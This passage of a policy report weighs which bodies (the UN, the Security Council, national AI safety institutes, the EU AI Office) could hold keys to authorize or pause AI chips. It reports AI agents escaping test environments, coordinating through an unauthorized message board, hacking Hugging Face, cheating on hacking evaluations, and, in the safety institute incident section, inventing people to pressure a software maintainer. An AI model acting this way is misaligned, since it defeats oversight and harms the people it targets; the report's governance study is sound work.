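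The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. In February 2026 it approved the Secretary-General's list of panel members by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions and about 70 states not voting. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year. Ministers speak, the panel presents its report, and companies and researchers join the discussions. The two co-chairs then write a summary, so governments do not have to agree on a text. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue in New York are also supposed to negotiate "common understandings" between governments on priorities for AI governance.

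The Assembly may decide whether to continue the two bodies at a review during the session that begins in September 2027, so neither could safely hold a key without a longer mandate.

### How fast the panel and the Dialogue work

In September 2026 the panel published a brief on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorized message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

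The panel's brief came out about two months after the attack, which is quick for a UN body. But the agents took about 17,600 actions in five days, according to a Hugging Face count cited in Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). An institution that signed chip authorizations weekly would have had to make eight or nine decisions before the brief was available.

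The Dialogue has moved more slowly. The UN launched it on 25 September 2025 and scheduled the first annual meeting for July 2026 in Geneva, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI and common methods of verifying its risks. He also wanted "credible and independent oversight". A signer would need these baselines, verification methods and oversight before it could justify refusing to authorize chips.

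### Three legal routes to a key

The Assembly could give a key to the panel or another UN office by passing a resolution. It can create bodies, appoint people and spend the UN's money, so it could pay for a hardware security module and staff to run it. But it can only recommend that states use the signatures. No government would have to require chipmakers to build in the UN's public key, and chips without that key would run as before.

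A treaty could require its members to make or import only chips that contain the UN's public key, and could name who signs the authorizations. It would bind only the states that joined, so if the United States did not join, the American companies that design most AI chips could omit the key. Taiwan's chip factories would need a special arrangement because Taiwan is not a UN member.

The Security Council can bind states that object. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must first determine that there is a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, which all member states have promised to carry out. The Council has used this power to impose general rules, as in 2004, when resolution 1540 required every state to pass and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. It has also created institutions,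 including the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993. It could therefore order states to require the locks on AI chips and could set up a signer, if no permanent member vetoed the decision.

Some governments would say that commercial chips fall outside the Council's remit. But France argued in September 2026 that AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within that remit, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Liberia's ambassador agreed and said the Council should not wait for a collapse before organizing a defence, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

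### How the Council would vote on a signature

The Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats, and the General Assembly elects the other ten members to two-year terms. No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat.

If a signer could withhold its signature only when the Security Council told it to, a member state would have to draft a resolution declaring a threat to peace and instructing the signer to stop. The Council could meet within hours, because every member keeps a representative in New York. The resolution would need nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member, though permanent members could abstain without blocking it. The General Assembly holds a debate after every veto, but it can only recommend action.

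If the signer instead needs the Council's approval every week before it signs, any permanent member can stop the chips with a veto. But a permanent member that wants the chips to run needs eight other members to vote yes and no veto from the other four permanent members.

Applying the invented figures from the three-signer example (a 2% chance per year of a wrongful stop and a 50% chance per crisis of a wrongful signature) to each permanent member's vote shows how much this matters. The calculation again assumes that the five act independently, and also that the elected members never block anything.

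| What needs the Council's vote | Effect of one veto | Unwanted stop, per year | Failed pause, per crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each signature | Chips stop | 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% | 0.5⁵ = 3.1% |
| Each refusal | Chips keep running | 0.02⁵ = 0.0000003% | 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9% |

If the Council controlled one key and had to vote to sign, any of its five permanent members could veto the signature, so the key would work like five keys under a 5-of-5 rule. If it had to vote to refuse, any one of them could veto the refusal, and the key would work like five keys under a 1-of-5 rule. Handing the decision to a committee would not help much, because the Council's sanctions committees work by consensus, which lets any of the 15 members block a decision.

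The Council has experience of both defaults in its sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions have no end date, so any permanent member can keep them in place by vetoing a resolution to lift them. But the Council had to renew the mandate of the panel of experts that monitored them each year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, although 13 of the 15 members voted for it, and the experts' work ended a month later. A single permanent member could likewise abolish a signer by vetoing the renewal of its mandate or, if the mandate had no end date, protect a signer that everyone else wanted to remove.

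Renewals also give members a chance to bargain. At the start of 2020, the UN could send aid into Syria through four border crossings without the government's consent. Russia, with China's support, used two renewals that year to cut the number to one. A weekly vote on AI chips would give members 52 such chances a year. The Council adopted only 46 resolutions on all subjects in 2024.

### A default that an alarm can reverse

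The Council's resolution on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined the two defaults. It lifted earlier sanctions, and they stayed lifted without further votes. But if a party to the deal formally complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only four of the 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and they returned at the end of the month.

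A chip scheme could work similarly. The signer would sign every week without asking the Council until a designated body raised an alarm. Signing would then stop after a fixed period unless the Council voted to continue. This would avoid weekly bargaining, and a state that opposed the pause could not veto it. Thirty days may be too long if a dangerous system is already running, so the period would probably have to be shorter.

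It is hard to decide whom to trust to raise the alarm. The scientific panel is an obvious candidate, but it would need a mandate to make recommendations and a way to decide within days. It would also become much more political, because a false alarm from the panel could halt the world's AI chips if a single permanent member supported it. Governments that let the list of 40 scientists pass in February 2026 would surely examine the next list more closely.

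Russia and China declared the return of sanctions on Iran legally void, which makes the sanctions harder to enforce. A government could also declare a refusal to sign authorizations for its chips void, but the chips would still stop working. This makes the scheme more effective than sanctions and also gives a permanent member a reason to veto its creation.

### What the Council heard on 23 September 2026

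Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. The United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The meeting of 23 September 2026, which France called while holding the Council's presidency, was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. In Puel's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot says France called the meeting because of accidents that summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other companies' systems.

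Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what advanced models can do, and secure channels for warning governments about threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common tests and for ways to verify that states keep their commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do.

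In Xinhua's account of these requests, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), nobody asks the Council for a power to stop chips. Bengio came closest by calling for licences for the most advanced AI, as Stanciuc reports. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down. The verification Amodei wants would help a signer, which needs to know what is running before it can decide whether to refuse.

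The American response was discouraging for anyone who wants a UN signer. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said AI's rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he had already told the Council that the United States totally rejected centralized international control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

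Russia's deputy ambassador accepted that humans must control AI but said each state should choose its own controls. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned of "digital hegemony" by major powers and called AI a shared asset of humanity. Fu wanted public oversight of technology companies and as much attention to development as to security. Britain's foreign secretary said the benefits of AI would come only with regulation, and Barrot urged governments to write common rules within the UN.

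Judging by these statements, the United States would veto a resolution to create a signer, and Russia might too. If a signer existed anyway and needed the Council's approval to refuse a signature, the United States would probably veto the pause as well. If the signer instead needed approval for each signature, the United States could not block a pause, but China or Russia could stop the chips on which America's lead in AI depends. An American government would be very unlikely to agree to that.

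The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, might accept more in private than the speeches suggest. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal on AI incidents that the two reached outside the UN's universal processes. That deal is far more limited than a shared off-switch, but it suggests that the Council would be more likely to endorse an arrangement the two had already made than to design one.

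### China's organization in Shanghai and Britain's compact

China has proposed a separate body for AI governance, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in July 2025, with Shanghai as the tentative headquarters, and President Xi Jinping was still seeking support for it at a summit of Pacific economies that November. China presented it mainly as a way to share AI with developing countries and coordinate rules. At that stage it was still a proposal, with no settled membership and no power over chips.

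An organization that starts this way could have wide membership in Africa and Asia and still fail the test of geographic balance if the United States did not join. Its independence would depend on its staff and voting rules, but a key kept in Shanghai would also be within reach of Chinese courts and police. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that American membership has not become more likely. Under a 3-of-3 rule, China might still want the organization to hold one key as a counterweight to a signer in a Western country.

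On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" under which nations would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact has no members yet, and Britain will seek agreement on it during its G20 presidency in 2027.

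The G20 brings together 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members include the United States and China, along with three countries that have no permanent seat on the Security Council: Japan, South Korea and India. The G20 works by consensus, so one determined government can prevent agreement even without a formal veto. Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) notes that President Trump rejects the global AI rules Burnham wants the G20 to adopt.

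The G20 could not hold a key itself, because it has no charter or permanent staff, and its presidency moves to another country every year. The host also strongly influences who takes part. In November 2025 Trump said that South Africa, a member, would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Florida. But the G20 can set up a body that outlasts a presidency, as it did in 2009 with the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system from Basel. The board has its own secretariat but relies on its members to carry out its recommendations. A signer created in the same way would still need national laws requiring chipmakers to build its public key into their chips.

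## National AI safety institutes signing together

Governments that cannot agree on a new world body could give authorization keys to the AI safety institutes they already run. Britain founded the first in November 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and other governments soon set up their own. Ten such offices now belong to an international network.

Suppose all ten institutes controlled a global signature. Each week they would exchange test results, and each would decide whether to approve. The chips would run if at least seven approved, so four refusals would start a pause.

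### Ten keys, or one key in ten shares

Each institute could create its own key. The manufacturer would then build ten public keys into every chip, and the chip would check for seven valid signatures. Alternatively, the institutes could hold shares of a single key, so the chip would need only one public key and check only one signature.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret among several holders. If the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it, the method can use a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give the holders the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and so reveal the key, but one point reveals nothing because a line through it can cross the axis anywhere. A 7 of 10 rule uses a curve that takes seven points to determine. Real schemes use very large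 numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

Threshold signatures let the holders sign each week without rebuilding the key on one computer, where its operator could copy it. Each holder computes a partial signature from its share, and seven of these combine into one ordinary signature. The holders can also create their shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists in one place.

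A split key makes it easier to change the membership. The three holders in the example could switch to the line y = 7 + 5x and hand out the points (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22). The key is still 7, but an old point no longer works with a new one, because (1, 10) and (2, 17) give 3 instead of 7. The institutes could therefore admit or expel a member without touching the chips, whereas separate keys fixed in silicon would require new chips. However, two holders who kept their old points can still work out the 7. If seven of ten shares are needed, an expulsion is safe only if fewer than seven old shares survive, and no holder can prove that they have deleted theirs.

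Separate keys make it easier to assign blame, since anyone can see which institutes signed. A threshold signature usually looks the same whoever contributed, unless the holders also publish their partial signatures. Separate keys also limit the damage from mistakes, because a flaw in one institute's equipment exposes only that institute's key. With a shared key, a flaw in how it was created could expose the only key in use.

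Both versions suit a weekly global signature better than per-chip licences. Petrie's design involves two billion licences a day, so a 7-of-10 rule would require institutes on five continents to produce 14 billion full or partial signatures a day.

### Who the institutes are

| Country | Where the body sits | Basis in law | Money or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Science ministry | None of its own | Over 100 technical staff, about $80 million a year |
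| United States | Commerce Department | None of its own | $10 million a year |
| Japan | Technology agency under the economy ministry | None of its own | About 30 staff in late 2025 |
| South Korea | State electronics research institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | About 30 staff planned at launch |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | S$50 million founding grant for its host centre |
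| Canada | Industry ministry | Government decision | C$50 million over five years |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | Government programme | About ₹205 million over five years |
| China | Association of universities and state laboratories | None of its own | Members' own staff |

The British staff figure comes from DSIT, the science ministry. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the American budget and puts it at about one-eighth of the British one. The figures for the other countries date from 2022 to 2025, so some of these bodies have probably grown. Japan's government, for example, has promised to expand its institute to about 200 people.

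A weekly signer might cost $5.5 million a year to run, more than half the American centre's budget. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously backed a bill to establish the centre in law and authorize $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it.

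Most of these bodies exist because a minister or agency decided to create them, and a later minister could close them the same way. Their parent ministries can also change. In late November 2026, the British institute's website still placed it in the science ministry, but the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) appeared under the names of the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

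Several institutes are also close to the security services. The British institute publishes work with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director in early 2026 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. AI Now, an American research institute, criticized the British institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. The American centre coordinates its tests with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Japan's defence ministry and National Security Secretariat belong to the committee that coordinates the Japanese institute.

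Buterin wanted at least one signer with no military affiliation. The British and American institutes would probably not meet that condition, but Singapore's university centre is more likely to.

### Testing a model is different from guarding a key

The British institute has the strongest testing record. DSIT says it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that it found major safety gaps in every leading model. Its blog, AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, lists results that a signer could use:

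- In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.
- In a comparison last summer, the best models that anyone can download were only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skill. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.
- In September, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

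The institute also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a signer could not take the scores at face value.

The American centre and the British institute jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before or around their release in late 2024. The American centre's published 2026 assessments include the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It tested Kimi K3 with the British institute, and they found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in hacking skill. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the centre also has newer agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

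The other institutes have done less. Japan's institute has published guides to evaluating models and simulating attacks on them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which belongs to the Chinese association, reported in July 2025 that none of the recent models it tested had crossed its "red lines" for severe risk. India's institute is newer and has published little testing.

This experience would help an institute decide when to refuse to sign, but it would do little to prepare it for guarding a key. Evaluators run unfamiliar and possibly hostile software, change their methods for each new model and can publish a week late, whereas a signer has to repeat the same procedure on the same equipment for years, always on time.

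The British institute had a serious security incident of its own in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave AI agents a hacking challenge with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

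Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, informed those affected and published a detailed account, as a signer should after a failure. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and the institute noticed it only because its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment soon enough.

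In another experiment, an agent confined to a test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators. An institute that held a key would need to keep it away from the models it tests, on separate equipment and with separate staff.

The American centre could get help from its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST certifies hardware security modules jointly with Canada's cyber security centre and runs a service that publishes a signed random number every minute. However, American budget disputes could interrupt the centre's signing. The federal government shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025, and a shutdown that long would cause the centre to miss six weekly signatures unless the signing staff were exempt.

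### New names and missions in London and Washington

On 14 February 2025, the British technology secretary announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Parliament that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. A critic quoted by UKAuthority objected that the government had cut bias in AI from the institute's scope.

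The narrower scope would matter little for a signer, because a signer needs to judge catastrophic dangers. The bigger worry is that a minister could change the mission by announcing it.

The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas, including tracking competition with China and helping American AI spread at home and abroad. The department also renegotiated the centre's earlier testing agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives.

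The US institute was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's tests as voluntary and unclassified. It also gives the centre the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A worldwide pause would be about as burdensome as regulation can be, so the centre could hardly take part in one without a new mission.

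Its leadership has also been unstable. The government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next one resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. In November, according to ABC News, two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Congress had asked in August why the centre had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of certain AI systems. It still publishes guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, open for comment until February 2027, but other signers would need the test results more.

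The British institute has kept publishing results, including unflattering ones about leading companies and itself. But there is no public record of it defying its own government, and until the end of September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. She left both posts for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to the institute's director that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

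Companies can also limit what the institute learns. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release. By September, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A signer that depended on voluntary access might have to decide without seeing the model that worried it most. Holding a key wouldn't necessarily help it get access, because refusing a global signature would punish every other company too.

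### The network and its gaps

The institutes' network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union (through its AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

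The network is not geographically balanced, because China and India are not members. It also has no members from Taiwan, Latin America or the Middle East.

So far the members have mainly worked on evaluation methods. A joint exercise in 2025 tested how to evaluate agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, which covers choosing tests, comparing results and getting a model to show its full ability. None of this commits them to agree on whether a model is too dangerous.

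In one paper, France's institute recommends that evaluators first establish what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Signers would need to agree before a crisis on which results would change their decision. In another paper, Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon. Signers might therefore have to halt the world's AI chips while keeping some of their reasons secret.

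The members also disagree about what the network is for. In February 2026 NIST (2026) said the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. That is normal in a negotiation over standards, but members that sign jointly would ideally put the shared danger first.

### Ten institutes, but fewer independent governments

In theory, ten institutes are much harder to capture than one. Buterin assumed that each member of a security council has a 10% chance of being "broken". If the same is true of each institute, and they fail independently, then requiring seven of ten signatures leaves about a one in 110,000 chance that enough are broken to force a wrong signature, compared with one in ten for a single signer. The chance that four or more are broken, and can wrongly stop the chips by refusing to sign, is about 1.3%.

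Each institute answers to its own government, and many of those governments depend on each other. The United States has defence treaties with six other members: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. Together, these seven countries could keep the chips running without anyone else's approval. If the other six always followed Washington, the chance of a wrong signature would return to about one in ten. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, which share intelligence as part of the Five Eyes alliance, would be just enough to stop the chips.

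American allies do not always follow Washington on AI. When the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Britain also refused, but the other five signed. In April 2026 Britain said it would work with France, Germany and Canada as fellow "middle powers" on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But defying the United States over a halt to its most valuable industry could have far more serious consequences than signing a declaration.

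If six institutes were already willing to sign, a government that wanted to end a pause would need to win over only one of the four that refused, which would be easier than capturing seven. To maintain the pause, all four would have to refuse every week for the one or two years that Buterin has in mind. A split key could hide their names from the public, but probably not from the governments whose institutes had signed.

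Adding China to the ten would improve the balance, but under a rule requiring, say, 8 of 11 members to sign, China could not block a signature by itself, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Chips could instead require signatures from two separate keys, one split among the network's members and the other among several Chinese institutions. Either side could then stop the world's chips by withholding its signature. India would still need a share of one of these keys or a third key of its own.

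## The EU AI Office and other regional regulators

The European Union takes part in the institutes' network through its AI Office. Most other members test models that companies agree to show them, but since August 2026, a developer that refuses to show a model to the EU has risked a fine.

### A department of the European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The office is not a separate legal entity. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines it as a "function" of the Commission and says that any reference to the office means the Commission, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

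If the EU held an authorization key, the Commission would own it. The 27 commissioners, one from each member state, would decide whether to sign, or would authorize an official to decide for them. They meet most Wednesdays, which would suit a weekly signature. They can decide by simple majority, so no government would have a veto. The EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from governments. The European Parliament can dismiss them, but only as a group and by a two-thirds majority.

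This protects the commissioners fairly well from any one European capital, but their other work could affect their judgment. They conduct the EU's trade negotiations with the United States and China, and a signature that American data centres depended on would be tempting to use as leverage. The Commission also wants Europe to build more AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, four of which work on subjects such as robotics, health and innovation. The other two, for compliance and AI safety, had 72 of the office's 145 staff in July, according to figures in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

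The Commission is closer to Buterin's non-military signer than the British or American institute is, because it commands no armed forces. But the AI Act excludes military AI, so the office, like the UN panel, has no mandate to examine it.

### From a letter to a recall

The office's strongest powers concern general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Time limit |
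|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents and answers | Set in each request |
| Evaluation | Test the model, with access to its code and weights | Set in each decision |
| Measures | Request that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None in the Act |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 21 days for the developer to answer the findings |

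If the EU AI Office hears that a model on sale might escape its developer's control, it can ask the developer for its safety documents under *Article 91* of the AI Act. If the answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk, it can test the model under *Article 92* after consulting a board of member states' representatives. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a test.

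*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request access to everything the developer's own employees can reach, including the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal how the AI Office is testing the model.

If the tests confirm the danger, the Commission can request a recall under *Article 93* of the AI Act. It may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The developer has to carry out a recall itself, and if it doesn't, the Commission can fine it under *Article 101*. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and wait at least 21 days for a reply. An institution that signs chip authorizations weekly would make three decisions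 in that time. The model could still be running after the developer had paid the fine.

In an emergency, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if the harm would be serious and there appears to be an infringement. The Commission wrote this power into its own procedural rules, but Article 93 of the Act provides only for requests. A company would probably challenge its first use on that ground.

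Companies can challenge any Commission decision under the Act at the EU's Court of Justice, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* shows. They have two months to do so, and the decision normally stays in force unless a judge suspends it. The case can take years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for anticompetitive rebates, and Intel won in October 2024, after four judgments.

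The Commission could repay Intel, but a company could not recover the months its chips had stood idle. This kind of review would also be too slow for weekly refusals. If a court took 18 months to rule on one, another 78 weekly signatures would have come due in the meantime. The judge who hears urgent applications would matter more, because that judge can order temporary measures within days. A court order to sign would be a useful check on abuse. Under a 3-of-3 rule, it could also end a pause if the other two signers were already willing to sign.

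Per-chip licences would also be hard to refuse quickly, because EU law generally gives a company the right to be heard before a decision that harms it individually. If the Commission gave a data centre's owner the same 21 days to respond before refusing a licence, it would have to issue three more weekly licences while it waited. A global refusal would not single out any company, so the Commission could probably act without hearing every chip owner first.

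### Whether the office could hold a key today

Current EU law would not let the office use a key to stop chips from working. The Commission has only the powers that the treaties and EU laws give it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act covers companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market. Chips are not AI systems or models. The Commission could create a key with a hardware security module, but chipmakers would not have to build the matching public key into their chips.

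The Act may also apply to a model too late to be much use for a pause. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside its scope. If they are right, the Commission could act against a model on sale but not against the earlier training run or tests, when an emergency pause might matter most.

A recall also does less than a chip shutdown. It takes a model off the EU market, but the developer can keep using it elsewhere. If the developer has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them still has a copy.

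The EU would need a new law to get a key, and the time this takes varies widely. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, while a package of amendments to it took just over eight months. The new law could require a lock on every AI chip sold or used in the EU. American and Asian chipmakers would then have to choose between making a European version and building the EU's public key into all their chips.

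### Seventy-two people and a panel

The safety unit is small for its task. Soares puts its staff at 38 in July, and The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports 36. The Commission gave a figure of more than 40 in reply to a parliamentary question, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It said most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The British institute has more than twice as many technical people.

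The AI Office's difficulties go beyond money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes a specialist on how hard it is to find people with the right expertise who are also EU citizens and willing to move to Brussels. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

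Outside experts make up for some of this. In June the Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members to two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It also hired Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

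The Commission already has experience guarding cryptographic keys. For about two decades, its research laboratory at Ispra in Italy has run the root key for digital tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. The root key signs the keys of national authorities, which certify the equipment and the drivers' cards, and the tachographs contain the matching public key. This is unusually close to what a chip signer would do, except that the root key signs only occasionally and nobody has to decide each week whether lorries may operate.

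### The first four months of enforcement

The EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor use. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request before it risks a fine.

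In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Constantin cited a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins that summer. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

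The EU AI Office sent its first letters requesting information three weeks after gaining new powers, which is quick for a regulator. It was still collecting information on 14 October, when the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests in a speech. An institution that signed chip authorizations every week would have made seven decisions between the letters and that speech. The Next Web reports that the office and its outside evaluators also struggled before August to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

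### More work from the omnibus, and threats from Washington

The EU amended the Act while the office was preparing to enforce it. The Commission proposed the "digital omnibus" in November 2025 to simplify the rules, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the office's enforcement powers did. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change.

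The omnibus gave the office more power and more work. It now has sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* says the office can also inspect companies remotely or on site. The omnibus calls for adequate staff but leaves funding to the normal budget process. It also gives the office up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request. In that time, a chip that needed weekly authorization would require about 17 signatures.

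The American government has been openly hostile to EU enforcement. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", Soares reports. Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway, and it sent its first requests for information within a month. This is a mildly encouraging sign of its independence, but such requests burden a company little, and the Commission has yet to order an American developer to withdraw a leading model. Stopping American chips would provoke a much stronger reaction than either step.

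### What Euratom inspectors can do

Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, the Commission already polices one dangerous technology directly. Its inspectors check civil nuclear material throughout the EU and have the right to enter any place, see any records and question anyone who handles the material. Operators report directly to the Commission rather than through their governments.

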